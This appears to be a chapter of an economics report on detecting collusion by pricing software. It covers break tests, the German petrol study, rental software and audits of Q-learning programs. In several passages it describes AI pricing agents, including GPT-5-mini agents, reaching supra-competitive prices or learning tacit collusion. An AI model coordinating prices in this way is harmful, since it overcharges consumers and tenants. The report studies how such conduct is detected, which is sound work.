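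Innocent events can produce breaks too. A new trade association may spread information that makes its members' prices more alike. If an inefficient firm leaves the market, the remaining firms have more similar costs, so their prices may move together more closely. A cartel can avoid an obvious break by raising prices in small steps. Learning programs may also raise prices gradually without aiming to avoid detection, as Calvano and colleagues' programs did over many thousands of rounds.

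To test for a break in a known week *τ*, an investigator fits one pricing equation to the whole record, then fits separate equations to the weeks before and after *τ*. The test statistic measures how much the split improves the fit:

$$F(\tau) = \frac{(S_0 - S_\tau)/k}{S_\tau/(n-2k)}$$

Here *S*₀ is the sum of squared errors from the single equation, *S*_*τ* is the sum from the two separate equations, *k* is the number of coefficients in each equation and *n* is the number of weeks.

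Suppose a petrol station averages six price changes a day for 50 weeks and eight a day for the next 50, with the weekly figures having a standard deviation of 2 around those averages. The equation is an average, so *k* = 1. Splitting the record at week 50 reduces the sum of squared errors from about 500 to 400, which gives *F* = 100 / (400/98), or about 24.5. Splitting it at week 25 gives an *F* of only about 7, because the second part includes weeks from both periods.

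An investigator who does not know the date can use the Quandt likelihood ratio test, which computes *F* for every week and takes the highest value. Searching many weeks makes a large value more likely by chance, so the threshold has to be higher. With one coefficient, a 5% false-positive rate and the usual practice of skipping the first and last 15% of the record, the threshold rises from 3.84 to 8.68. Harrington warns that an investigator who picks the date by looking at the prices and then applies the ordinary test will find breaks that are not there.

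### The German petrol study

Break tests are central to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), the main field study of pricing software. It examines petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government unit, so the study draws on a nearly complete record of prices. Unknown costs are also less of a problem with petrol, because researchers can subtract the wholesale price from the retail price to get a station's margin.

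The record did not show which stations used the software, so Assad and colleagues had to infer it from the prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain the method in an article that is also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team chose four markers of behaviour that the software should change:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes
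- how strongly it responded to crude oil shocks
- how strongly it responded to local weather shocks

For each marker at each station, the team took the week with the highest *F* as the best break date. They classified a station as an adopter if the break dates for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this criterion.

Four markers make six pairs, so some stations will have met the rule by coincidence. But coincidental breaks would be spread over the whole period, and most of the breaks the team found fell in the summer of 2017, about when vendors were advertising the software. This is good evidence that something changed in the industry at that time, but weaker evidence about any single station, which might have changed its behaviour because it got a new manager or a new rival.

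A later change in German rules shows how the markers could mislead in another year. Since April 1, 2026, the rules have let petrol stations raise prices only once a day, at noon. DICE (2026), a competition research institute in Düsseldorf, compared two weeks of data before and after the change and reports that petrol margins rose by about six cents a litre. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins*, the full 2026 study, found lower margins in the morning and higher ones from noon to midnight. A break test that spanned the rule change could find new pricing behaviour and higher margins at stations whose software had not changed.

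### From adoption to margins

Even a perfect list of adopters would not show that the software raised margins, because a skilled manager might install it and also run a more profitable station. Assad and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a factor that affects whether a station adopts the software but should affect its margin in no other way. They chose adoption by the brand's headquarters, which can subsidise the technology and train staff to use it. Headquarters' decisions were also hidden, so they used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy.

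Suppose half of one brand's stations adopt algorithmic pricing and none of another brand's do, and average margins rise by 0.5 cents a litre more at the first brand. If the brands are alike in every other relevant way, the adopting half must account for the whole difference, so adoption raised those stations' margins by 1 cent. This reasoning does not depend on which managers chose to adopt. It would fail if the first brand's headquarters had made another change at the same time, such as introducing a loyalty scheme that let all its stations charge more.

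In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) checked the result with a different instrument, the quality of local broadband, which most of this software needs. The estimates were similar but somewhat larger. A brand's other policies would not normally vary with local broadband quality, so this check reduces the worry about headquarters.

Adopting pricing software raised stations' margins by about 15% on average, according to Clark and Ershov. The published study found an increase only at stations with competitors nearby. This matters because software can make a station more profitable without weakening competition, for example by predicting demand better. A station with no local rivals should benefit from that too. But in the 2021 draft, which treated each postcode as a market, such stations saw no statistically significant change in average margins.

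Assad and colleagues then compared markets with two or three stations according to how many had adopted. Margins rose only where all of them had. Clark and Ershov put the increase at almost 40%, relative to markets where no station had adopted. A notice for a talk Ershov gave after publication, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), put it at 30%. For markets with exactly two stations, a 2020 working paper by Assad reported 28% and the 2021 draft 38%. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the pattern held when the team changed its markers and its estimate of how many stations had adopted.

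The study gives good evidence that margins rise when all the rivals in a small market adopt pricing software. Better management or forecasts alone cannot easily explain both this increase and the result for partial adoption, since they should help a station whatever its neighbours do. The argument relies on an inferred list of adopters and on the assumption that headquarters affected margins only through the software.

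### How the software could have raised margins

In the 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues suggested that the programs had learned to collude tacitly. Margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted them, which would fit slow learning. In two-station markets where both had adopted them, each station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but its response to price increases did not change. Stations have little reason to cut prices if they expect their rivals to match every cut.

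This evidence is suggestive, but part of it follows from how the team identified adopters. One marker of adoption was a change in how quickly a station responded to its competitors, so adopters should show some change in their responses. The difference between cuts and increases is more informative, but a simple instruction never to be undercut would also produce it, without any learning. Price matching was already familiar in this market, where Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in 2015.

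The delay is also hard to interpret. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares the German market, where prices change about once an hour on average, with the million or so rounds that Calvano and colleagues' programs needed to settle. At one round an hour, a million rounds take 114 years. Commercial programs may learn much faster, partly because they start with historical data, and the paper uses a more modern learning method to get around the problem. But we cannot tell from a one-year delay alone what the programs were learning, or whether the stations' staff were simply getting better at using them.

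Software can also raise prices without colluding. Brown and MacKay, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, study programs that commit a firm to reacting to competitors' price changes. If one firm's software reliably matches price cuts within minutes, its rival may decide on its own that cutting is pointless. Prices then rise because one firm reacts faster or more predictably than before, even if neither firm's program has learned to punish the other.

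Another possibility is that rival stations bought their software from the same company. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted a program from one developer, a2i Systems. A shared supplier could pass information between its customers or simply give them all the same pricing rule. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) found evidence of a related effect in electricity markets, where bids for batteries moved together more closely when the same provider had constructed them.

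The German results only partly match theory. Harrington (2020), in *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition*, modelled software from an outside developer that adjusts prices to rapid changes in demand. In his model, competition weakens even when only one firm adopts the software, and weakens further as more firms do. The German study found higher margins under full adoption but no increase under partial adoption. The effect of a single adopter may have been too small to detect, or a different mechanism may explain the results.

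Pricing software does not always raise prices. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that online sellers who began using automatic repricing tools cut their prices by about 17%, and that prices across their markets fell by about 10%. The companies that supply these tools responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage competitors to raise theirs. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could choose whether to use a pricing algorithm. It found only limited evidence that algorithms encouraged collusion. Software that follows every price cut can start a price war or discourage one, depending on how the other sellers react.

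An investigator in Germany would need to know which program each station used, and the price record does not show this. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software, so they can compare markets where rivals use the same program with markets where they use different ones.

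## Inferring from demand and prices whether sellers act as one

In the two-seller market, a price of 1.70 could come from competition at a unit cost of 1.26 or from coordination at a unit cost of 1.00. A conduct test tries to tell the two apart when nobody outside the firms knows the cost. The investigator estimates how buyers respond to prices, works out the unit cost that competition and coordination would each imply, and judges which cost is more believable.

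### From prices to implied costs

The investigator first needs sales as well as prices, to estimate how many customers a seller loses when it raises its price and how many of those go to its rival. The next step assumes that sellers have chosen their most profitable prices, so that no small change would help them. If seller *i* gives a weight *τ* to the profit of its rival *j*, this condition is

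$$q_i + (p_i - c_i)\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial p_i} + \tau\,(p_j - c_j)\frac{\partial q_j}{\partial p_i} = 0$$

The first term is what the seller gains by charging its remaining customers slightly more. The second is the profit it loses on customers who leave, and the third is the profit its rival makes on those who switch to it. A seller that maximises its own profit ignores the third term (*τ* = 0), while sellers that maximise joint profit count it in full (*τ* = 1).

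When both sellers charge 1.70 and each serves 43.5% of customers, a small price rise by one seller reduces its own share at a rate of 0.983 per unit of price and increases its rival's share at a rate of 0.755. The two hypotheses then give:

- own profit: 0.435 − 0.983 (*p* − *c*) = 0, so the markup is 0.44 and the implied cost is 1.26
- joint profit: 0.435 − (0.983 − 0.755)(*p* − *c*) = 0, so the markup is 1.91 and the implied cost is −0.21

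Joint profit maximisation would imply a cost below zero, which is impossible, so these sellers are not doing it. The true cost in this market is 1.00, and at that cost a price of 1.70 satisfies the condition when *τ* is about 0.48. Each seller therefore prices as if it valued its rival's profit about half as much as its own. An investigator who compared only joint profit maximisation and competition would miss this and pick competition, because the cost it implies, 1.26, looks plausible.

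### Something that moves markups but not costs

Both implied costs are often believable. If the sellers charge 1.92, the implied cost is 1.53 under competition and 1.00 under joint profit maximisation, and the investigator cannot tell from the price alone which is right. The investigator then needs an instrument, here something that changes the markup sellers want to charge without changing their costs.

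Suppose the sellers are bookshops and the town library extends its opening hours. Buying nothing becomes more attractive, so *a*₀ rises from 0 to 0.25, while the shops still pay the same for their books. Competing shops would cut their price only to 1.88, because they were already holding each other's prices down. Shops that acted as one would cut to 1.75, because the library is the main competition they face.

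| Hypothesis | Implied cost before, at 1.92 | Implied cost after, if the price is 1.88 | Implied cost after, if the price is 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.38 |
| Joint profit | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.00 |

If the price falls to 1.75, competition can explain this only if the sellers' cost per book happened to fall by about 15 cents just when the library changed its hours. Joint profit maximisation can explain the same price without any change in cost.

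Real costs change for many reasons, so one event is not enough. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson developed a procedure that uses many products and markets. For each hypothesis, the investigator computes the implied costs and removes whatever observable features of the products explain, which leaves an unexplained cost *ω*. The investigator also uses the instruments to predict *g*, the difference between the two hypotheses' markups for each product. Under the correct hypothesis, *ω* and *g* should be unrelated. The test compares how badly each hypothesis fails this requirement:

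$$Q_h = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \omega_k^{h}\, g_k\right)^2, \qquad T = \frac{Q_{\text{own}} - Q_{\text{joint}}}{\text{standard error}}$$

Here *N* is the number of observations and *h* is the hypothesis. At the usual 5% level, a *T* above 1.96 favours joint profit maximisation and a *T* below −1.96 favours own-profit maximisation. Between these values, the test does not distinguish the two hypotheses.

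The procedure only ranks the two hypotheses, and both may be wrong. The GPT-5-mini agents that Keppo and colleagues tested had a unit cost of 1.00 and charged 2.31. At that price, the implied cost is 2.00 if each agent maximises its own profit and 1.92 if they maximise joint profit. Both figures are far above the actual cost, so neither hypothesis describes the agents' behaviour.

### Rents set by shared software

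Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, applied this test to US apartment buildings whose managers use software that recommends rents. The two dominant programs were YieldStar, owned by RealPage, and LRO, which RealPage bought in December 2017. Managers reportedly accept 80% to 90% of the recommendations. The software estimates how tenants respond to rent, but outsiders don't know whether it does so for each building separately or for all its users as a group. If it used the group estimate, it would recommend a rent close to the joint-profit rent.

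The data cover 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments in 50 metropolitan areas, with asking rents and occupancies for each year from 2005 to 2019. Calder-Wang and Kim collected adoption dates by hand from archived conference surveys, press releases and management companies' social media profiles, whereas Assad and colleagues had to infer adoption from prices. Calder-Wang and Kim found that by 2019, 25% of buildings and 34% of apartments used the software, and the 20 largest management companies had all adopted it. They count 2.42 million apartments using the software, close to the 2.55 million they estimate from RealPage's disclosures.

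In 2009, at the bottom of the recession, buildings that used the software charged about 4% less rent than similar buildings in the same city that did not. Coordination would have raised rents, so this is good evidence that the software helped managers react to falling demand. By 2015, users charged almost 3% more than non-users, which could reflect either a faster reaction to the recovery or coordination.

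Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods. As the share of a neighbourhood's apartments using YieldStar went from none to all, rents in those apartments rose by about 4% and occupancy fell by 4 percentage points. The pattern was the same for LRO. Faster reactions alone should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. But larger cost increases in neighbourhoods with many users would also raise rents and lower occupancy, so the comparison does not settle whether the landlords acted as one.

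The conduct test uses demand estimates for ten cities from 2009 to 2019, based on rents, occupancies and census data on which households live in which kinds of apartment. A typical building that raised its rent by 1% would lose about 3% of its tenants, but if all the buildings in the data did so, they would together lose only 1.3%. Landlords can therefore gain by acting together, but the gain is limited because about 79% of tenants who leave one of these buildings move to rental housing outside the dataset.

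Calder-Wang and Kim's instruments were measures of how closely a building resembles its rivals in age, number of bedrooms and quality. A landlord with many near-identical rivals cannot charge a large markup, but the resemblance should not affect the cost of running the building. In their model, the cost of filling another apartment could also rise steeply as a building approached full occupancy.

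| Group tested for joint profit maximisation | Period | *T* |
|---|---|---|
| LRO users | 2009–2017 | 2.21 |
| RealPage users | 2009–2017 | 2.82 |
| Users of both programs, after the takeover | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |
| LRO users together with RealPage users, before the takeover | 2009–2017 | 0.46 |

The first two rows favour joint profit maximisation among users of the same program. These figures come from the results table; Calder-Wang and Kim give 2.67 and 2.93 in their text, which lead to the same conclusion. The result also held when they treated all buildings run by one management company as a single seller, so common management alone does not explain it.

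The other two rows are inconclusive. RealPage says that it kept the two programs and their databases separate after the takeover, which may explain why the evidence for full coordination across the merged group is weak. In the last row, the data do not settle whether users of different programs were competing.

### The size of the markup

In 2019, markups averaged $25 a month more per apartment under joint profit maximisation than under own-profit maximisation, or about 1.4% of the average rent. Calder-Wang and Kim apply this to the 4.2 million apartments priced with the software nationwide and get $105 million a month. That comes to about $1.26 billion a year, although they state $1.5 billion. They consider the estimate a lower bound, because landlords without the software would probably raise their rents too when their rivals did.

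In slides with the same title for a Federal Trade Commission conference, Calder-Wang and Kim lead with $53 a month. That figure assumes all users of the two programs set prices as one after the takeover, the hypothesis the test could not confirm. The White House Council of Economic Advisers also concluded, in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), that ending coordination would reduce markups by an economically meaningful amount.

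The $25 is a difference between two models, and it assumes that users of the same program give each other's profits full weight. If the true weight was lower, the extra markup was smaller too. The evidence for some weight is stronger than for full weight. When Calder-Wang and Kim compared own-profit maximisation with a *τ* of only 0.1, *T* was 2.97 for LRO and 3.39 for RealPage. When they compared a *τ* of 0.9 with a *τ* of 1, *T* was 0.8 for LRO, which is inconclusive, and 2.0 for RealPage, which is barely enough to favour full weight.

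The test also cannot show how the software arrived at these rents. It might have learned to coordinate, or its developers might have programmed it to maximise joint profit. It might also have underestimated how readily tenants leave, as revenue-management software can when it ignores competitors. Any of these would produce similar rents and occupancies. The slides describe the findings as "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

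### What the other landlords were doing

In an earlier version of the study, *Coordinated vs Efficient Prices* (2023), Calder-Wang and Kim reached a different answer. They tested conduct only in Seattle, where own-profit maximisation fitted better than full coordination. Moderate coordination fitted better than own-profit maximisation, but only if they assumed that landlords without the software were pricing close to their own best level. The less sophisticated they assumed those landlords to be, the harder it became to find evidence of coordination.

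The 2026 version removes this dependence. The software does not recommend rents to non-users, so Calder-Wang and Kim assume that it does not coordinate with them either. A user's pricing condition then includes only its own profit and that of fellow users. Similarly, in the two-seller example, a competing seller's implied markup depends on its own market share at the prices actually charged, whatever the rival's reason for its price. The argument must also allow users and non-users to have different cost patterns, since installing the software may change how a building runs.

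This convincingly answers the objection about non-users, but it does not fully explain why the result changed, because the new version also uses ten cities instead of one and a new estimate of demand.

Measuring the software's overall effect on rents still requires knowing how non-users set prices. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that non-users' markups were 49% above their most profitable level in 2009–2011 and 29% below it in 2016–2019. Some of the gap between users and non-users in the later years therefore came from non-users charging less than the most profitable price, rather than from coordination.

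### Better information without coordination

Rental software gathers data from many landlords, so its users may know more about demand than they otherwise would. Competing sellers who learn that demand is strong will charge more.

Suppose demand in the two-seller market is normal in half of all weeks and weak in the other half. In weak weeks, *a*₀ rises to 1 and most customers buy nothing. Competing sellers who cannot tell which kind of week it is will charge about 1.42 every week. If a data service tells both sellers which kind it is, they will charge 1.47 in normal weeks and 1.31 in weak ones. An observer who looked only at normal weeks would see the price rise by 5 cents when the sellers joined the service, even though each still maximised its own profit.

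The conduct test assumes that sellers know the demand they face, so it can also give wrong results when they are uncertain about it. If the uninformed sellers charge 1.42 every week, the own-profit condition gives an implied cost of 0.94 in normal weeks and 1.13 in weak ones, although the true cost is always 1.00. An investigator who used the change in demand as an instrument would find that implied costs moved with it, and might wrongly take this as evidence against competition.

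Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, address this problem with a concept called Bayes correlated equilibrium, in which a hypothetical mediator privately recommends a price to each seller. The recommendations form an equilibrium if no seller expects to gain by charging a different price, given what its recommendation reveals about demand and the other sellers. Together, these equilibria include every pattern of prices that competing sellers could produce in a single round, whatever they know, so the investigator doesn't have to guess what the software tells its users.

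Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues compute the range of costs at which competition could produce the observed rents under some state of information. If any believable cost falls within the range, better information could explain the rents. If none does, they conclude that landlords must be sustaining the rents by punishing those who charge less. The abstract of their January 2026 draft, which they call preliminary, gives no estimate of which case US rents fall into. Allowing for any state of information widens the range of possible costs, so the method is likely to leave more cases undecided than an ordinary conduct test.

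### When rivals are full

Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* that landlords have little to gain from coordination. If one landlord raises its rent, some tenants leave, but they cannot move to a rival building that has no vacancies. ∂*q*ⱼ/∂*p*ᵢ is then zero, so the third term of the pricing condition disappears. The same rent would maximise both joint profit and the landlord's own profit, so a conduct test could not distinguish coordination from independent pricing.

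Doane and colleagues summarise a model by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*. Tenants arrive at random, stay for an uncertain time and leave, and new arrivals cannot choose full buildings. The model compares landlords who know only their own occupancy, landlords who know everyone's, and landlords who maximise joint profit. The gain from joint pricing shrinks as occupancy rises. Sharing occupancy data makes competition fiercer, because landlords cut rents when they see that rivals have vacancies. They add that better forecasts also lower rents, because a landlord who is less uncertain about future demand has less reason to hold an apartment empty in the hope of a better-paying tenant.

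Average US apartment occupancy was 94.3% in February 2026, which Doane and colleagues consider high enough that landlords gain very little from each other's rent increases. But an average building in Calder-Wang and Kim's data has 194 apartments, about 11 of which would be empty at that rate, so many buildings can take in some of a rival's tenants. Calder-Wang and Kim's model may overstate the gain, because renters can still choose a building that has no vacancies, although the cost of filling an apartment rises as a building fills up.

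The two sides disagree more about what the effect means than about its size. Doane and colleagues accept an increase of about 1.5% as the best published estimate and attribute its small size, compared with typical cartel overcharges, to scarce capacity. Their argument gives a reason to expect small markups but does not test whether landlords coordinated. Froeb and Tschantz disclose that they have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

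### Tests that need less data

A full conduct test requires a detailed model of demand, and an error in that model affects every implied cost. In *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct*, Hong, Kim and Kim (2025) avoid the need for such a model when each firm sells several products. A firm like this considers its other products when it sets the price of each one, because it doesn't want to take sales from itself. If two firms collude, each will consider the other's products in the same way.

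The investigator fits two equations to the prices. The first uses the features of the firm's other products, such as the size and power of its other cars, and the second adds the features of the suspected partner's products. If the second equation fits significantly better, that is evidence of collusion. In the South Korean car market, joint pricing by brands with the same parent company fit the data better than separate pricing by brand or collusion between companies. The test found no collusion among instant noodle makers in the 2010s, although the competition authority had long suspected them. Hong and colleagues note that court rulings and earlier studies support the same conclusion.

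The test would not work in the two-seller market, because a firm with a single product has no other products to compare. It can also give wrong results if firms buy from the same suppliers, since one firm's products may then affect another's costs. The test also assumes that unit cost does not change with output, so it is poorly suited to apartment buildings that are nearly full.

Hespanhol and Aswani (2020), in *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments*, ask the broader question of whether any competitive equilibrium of a given form could explain the prices. Their observer sees prices and a public demand shock but no sales figures, and assumes that demand is linear with unknown coefficients and that competing sellers set prices close to, but not exactly at, their best ones. The method uses a condition called a variational inequality, which holds when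 no seller can gain by changing its price. The method is called "inverse" because the observer starts from the prices and works back to the demand that would make them an equilibrium.

For prices below a known cap, the distance from equilibrium in round *t* is

$$\varepsilon_t = -\sum_i p_{i,t}\, m_i(p_{1,t}, p_{2,t}, s_t; \theta_i)$$

where *m*ᵢ is the rate at which seller *i*'s profit would change if it raised its price, *s* is the public shock and *θ*ᵢ is the set of unknown demand coefficients. A seller charging 5 that would gain profit at a rate of 0.2 by cutting its price adds 1.0 to the gap. The observer picks the coefficients that make the total gap as small as possible, then checks whether the remaining gaps follow the distribution expected of competitors who make small mistakes. In the simulations this was an exponential distribution, in which small gaps are common and large ones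 rare. If the gaps depart too far from that shape, the observer rejects competition.

Hespanhol and Aswani simulated two sellers at eight sample sizes, from 10 to 500 rounds. The test correctly classified competing sellers at every size and colluding sellers at every size except 10 rounds. With 50 rounds, the largest difference between the observed and expected distributions was 0.089 for competitors and 0.301 for colluders, against a threshold of 0.150. Hespanhol and Aswani ran each case only once, so their results can't be used to estimate the test's false-positive rate or power. They also gave the observer each seller's true *m* at one pair of prices, which a real regulator would not have.

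The test checks the shape of the gaps but not their size. In the 10-round case that it missed, the colluding sellers' average gap was about 8, compared with 0.03 for the competing sellers, but ten observations were too few to show that the shape was wrong. Competing sellers can fail the test if their mistakes have a different shape. This may happen with programs that are still learning, or with the seller in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' market that draws its prices at random and threatens nobody.

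## Changing the conditions and watching how agents respond

A conduct test may show that two sellers charge too much for each to be maximising its own profit, but it doesn't show what either would do if the other cut its price. As long as neither cuts its price, the price record is the same whether the threat of a price war deters them or they make no threats.

An investigator can tell these cases apart only if something disturbs the market. The investigator can feed chosen prices to a program, retrain it, replace its rival, or wait for an event with a similar effect.

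### Feeding prices to a program

Harrington proposes that investigators enter market conditions into a pricing program and record the prices it outputs. This takes more access than an outside observer has, but the investigator doesn't have to understand the code. Harrington expects the code to be uninformative for programs based on deep learning. The investigator could vary only the rivals' prices and repeat the test across a representative sample of demand conditions.

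The table shows how four simple programs would respond in the two-seller market.

| Program | Rival last charged 1.70 | Rival last charged 1.57 | Rival last charged 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Punishes any cut | 1.70 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Matches the rival | 1.70 | 1.57 | 1.47 |
| Maximises this round's profit | 1.57 | 1.51 | 1.47 |

If two copies of the fixed program start at 1.70, they stay there. The same is true of the punishing and matching programs, so all three produce the same price record. A single lower price from the rival is enough to tell the three programs apart.

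Harrington would call a program "not collusive" if its price does not depend on rivals responding in a particular way, such as following a price increase. But the test shows only how the program responds to its rivals, not which of their responses it relies on. Competitive programs react to rivals too, as the last row shows. Harrington therefore suggests simulating many markets to find the reactions that appear when prices end up high but not when they are competitive. Researchers would then ban those reactions and rerun the simulations to see whether prices fall. His first candidate is price matching, which is common in known cartels, whereas a seller in standard models of competition only partly follows a rival's price cut.

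He judges a proposed ban by its likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{collusive})}{P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{competitive})}$$

The coin-toss test described earlier caught about 80% of loosely coordinated pairs and flagged 2% of innocent ones, so the ratio of its power to its false-positive rate is about 40.

Harrington acknowledges that there may be too many possible inputs to try, and that a program that is still learning may no longer behave as it did when it set the suspicious prices. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) examines whether a program's responses alone can reveal collusion to someone who knows neither demand nor the competitive price. Its example has two sellers and only three possible prices, yet allows 101 equilibria.

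### What a price war proves

Calvano and colleagues' main evidence that their programs had learned to punish came from forcing one program to cut its price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated this test on 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs, which were frozen after training. The other program cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices later returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006.

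They then forced one program to raise its price to the joint-profit level. In 960 pairs, the rival responded by lowering its price, much as it had after a cut. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) had already reported price wars after price increases. A price war after a cut is therefore weak evidence of a rule against undercutting, although it could still be punishment, since a program could punish any departure from the usual price.

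The return to high prices is also less informative than it looks. Two frozen programs that remember one round can face only 225 situations, and each situation always leads to the same next one. In 914 of the pairs, all 225 eventually led to the same price or cycle of prices, so the programs would have returned to it after any disturbance. Programs with random tables returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained programs.

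A price cut has to be judged by its profit after the rival has reacted. The forced one-round cut lost money in 92% of pairs, which supports Calvano and colleagues. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each frozen rival, that plan raised a program's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. They conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try the profitable deviations. The average gain was smaller, 10.4%, in five pairs trained under a stopping rule like the original one.

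Other learning methods may produce threats that work. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports punishment in every run where the programs reached equilibrium play, and in about 20% of the runs where a price cut was profitable. In the second group, the punishment was too weak to deter the cut. An investigator therefore has to measure how much the punishment costs the program that cut its price, not just observe that prices fell.

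### Programs that punish themselves

Harrington illustrates his approach with a very simple market, where the law could prevent collusion by banning programs that base their prices on a rival's past prices. He does not recommend that rule for real markets. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, showed that the rule can fail even in a simple market.

He used Q-learning programs like Calvano and colleagues', but each could see only its own last price. The market had two sellers, five possible prices and a unit cost of 1. Customers switched sellers more readily than in the standard market, with *μ* at 0.05 instead of 0.25. In 100 simulations, the programs usually settled after 500,000 to 1.5 million rounds, at prices closer to the joint-profit level than to the competitive one.

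Courthoud then forced one program to make the most profitable one-round price cut. Its rival could not observe the cut and did not react. In the next round, the first program charged even less, which reduced its own profit, and then returned to the high price.

The standard two-seller market shows how this can discourage price cuts. Suppose the rival always charges 1.70. A program that cuts its price from 1.70 to 1.57 gains 0.017 that round. If its table then sets its price at 1.30, it earns 0.067 less than usual in the next round, so the cut appears unprofitable. The program would earn more by staying at 1.57, but it has to make two unusual choices in a row to discover this. If it experiments once in 1,000 rounds, that happens about once in a million rounds.

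A program like this would pass Harrington's input test, because its output does not depend on the rival's price. Reading its table would reveal the self-punishment, but more complex programs have no table that a person can read. Courthoud argues that the behaviour meets Harrington's definition of collusion, since it rewards high prices and punishes low ones. But Harrington also describes collusion as one firm influencing its rivals' future prices, which doesn't happen here. The behaviour is closer to the stalled learning described earlier.

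*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) found that when sellers change their prices at different times, collusive outcomes depend strongly on the inputs the programs use to set prices. Restricting those inputs may therefore make collusion less likely, but it doesn't prove that the programs are competing.

### Retraining one seller

Courthoud proposes a test that doesn't require anyone to interpret the program. If a program can learn to collude, he reasons, it should also be able to learn to exploit a colluding rival. The test has four steps:

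1. Let the programs settle.
2. Freeze every program except one.
3. Make that program experiment as much as it did at the start, and let it learn until it settles again.
4. Check whether it now earns more.

Courthoud tried the test on Calvano and colleagues' programs, on his own programs that could not see their rivals, and on a program facing a seller that always charged the competitive price. Retraining raised profits in the first two cases. It changed nothing in the third, where the program had nothing to exploit because the best reply to that seller is to charge the competitive price too. Courthoud presents the results as graphs and gives no detection rate or false-positive rate.

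The test detects whether a rival leaves profit for someone else to take, which is not quite the same as detecting collusion. Suppose a seller would answer any cut from 1.70 by charging 1.47 forever. With a discount factor of 0.95, cutting to 1.57 is worth 0.321 + 19 × 0.223 = 4.56, while holding at 1.70 is worth 6.08. A retrained program would therefore return to 1.70, and the test would find no collusion, although a high price sustained by threats is the textbook case of it. If the rival instead charged 1.70 whatever the other seller did, the retrained program would gain by cutting its price, and the test would flag the pair.

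Courthoud acknowledges that retraining would find nothing if the rival's threats were fully credible. He assumes that Q-learning programs aren't sophisticated enough to make such threats, and the best-plan calculation by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso supports this assumption. In all but one of their 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have earned more against its frozen rival. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat that gain as evidence that nothing enforces the high prices, whereas Courthoud treats it as a sign of collusion. Both readings fit programs that have settled on high prices together without learning to defend them properly.

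Unlike looking for punishment, the test can detect high prices that involve no threats. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' market, retraining the learner would not change its price, because it already charges its best price. But the seller that charges random prices would, if retrained, learn to undercut the learner. An investigator therefore has to retrain each seller in turn.

### Using a seller's own experiments

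Retraining is impractical in a real market. Courthoud notes that firms would lose money while their programs experimented, and that all the other programs would have to stop learning in the meantime. He therefore tried to get the same information from past data. Each random price a program tries while learning is a small natural experiment that shows how the market reacted.

The investigator needs one seller's record of its situation *s*, its price *p*, its profit and the situation that followed. For each pair of situation and price, the investigator averages the *k* most recent cases:

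$$\hat{\pi}(s,p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\pi_j, \qquad \hat{P}(s' \mid s,p) = \frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ cases followed by } s'}{k}$$

These estimates give the profit from each price and the chance of each situation that could follow. The investigator uses them to calculate the value of every choice:

$$\hat{Q}(s,p) = \hat{\pi}(s,p) + \delta\sum_{s'}\hat{P}(s' \mid s,p)\,\max_{p'}\hat{Q}(s',p')$$

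The test suggests collusion if the prices with the highest values differ from those the seller actually charges and earn more against its rival. Suppose both sellers normally charge 1.70, which is worth 6.08. If the rival never reacted to past trials of 1.57, charging 1.57 from now on is worth 0.321 / 0.05 = 6.42, so the seller has been passing up profit. If the rival responded to each trial by charging 1.47 for one round, a cut is worth only 6.02, less than keeping the price at 1.70.

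Including older cases makes the averages less noisy, but the rival may have changed its behaviour since then. Courthoud used only the most recent case. The recalculated strategies charged more competitive prices in both collusive settings. Profits appeared to rise but were very noisy when the programs could see only their own prices, and profits were not significantly higher in Calvano and colleagues' setting. When the rival charged the competitive price, the method found no better strategy.

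A summary on Courthoud's website, also called *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, describes this version of the test as "extremely successful" in simulations, but the test detected a change in prices more reliably than the gain in profit it was designed to detect. It also needs data on one firm's profits, which outsiders rarely have, and a record that includes experiments. A program that has stopped experimenting, or a language model that holds its price steady, produces few experiments.

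### Replacing a rival

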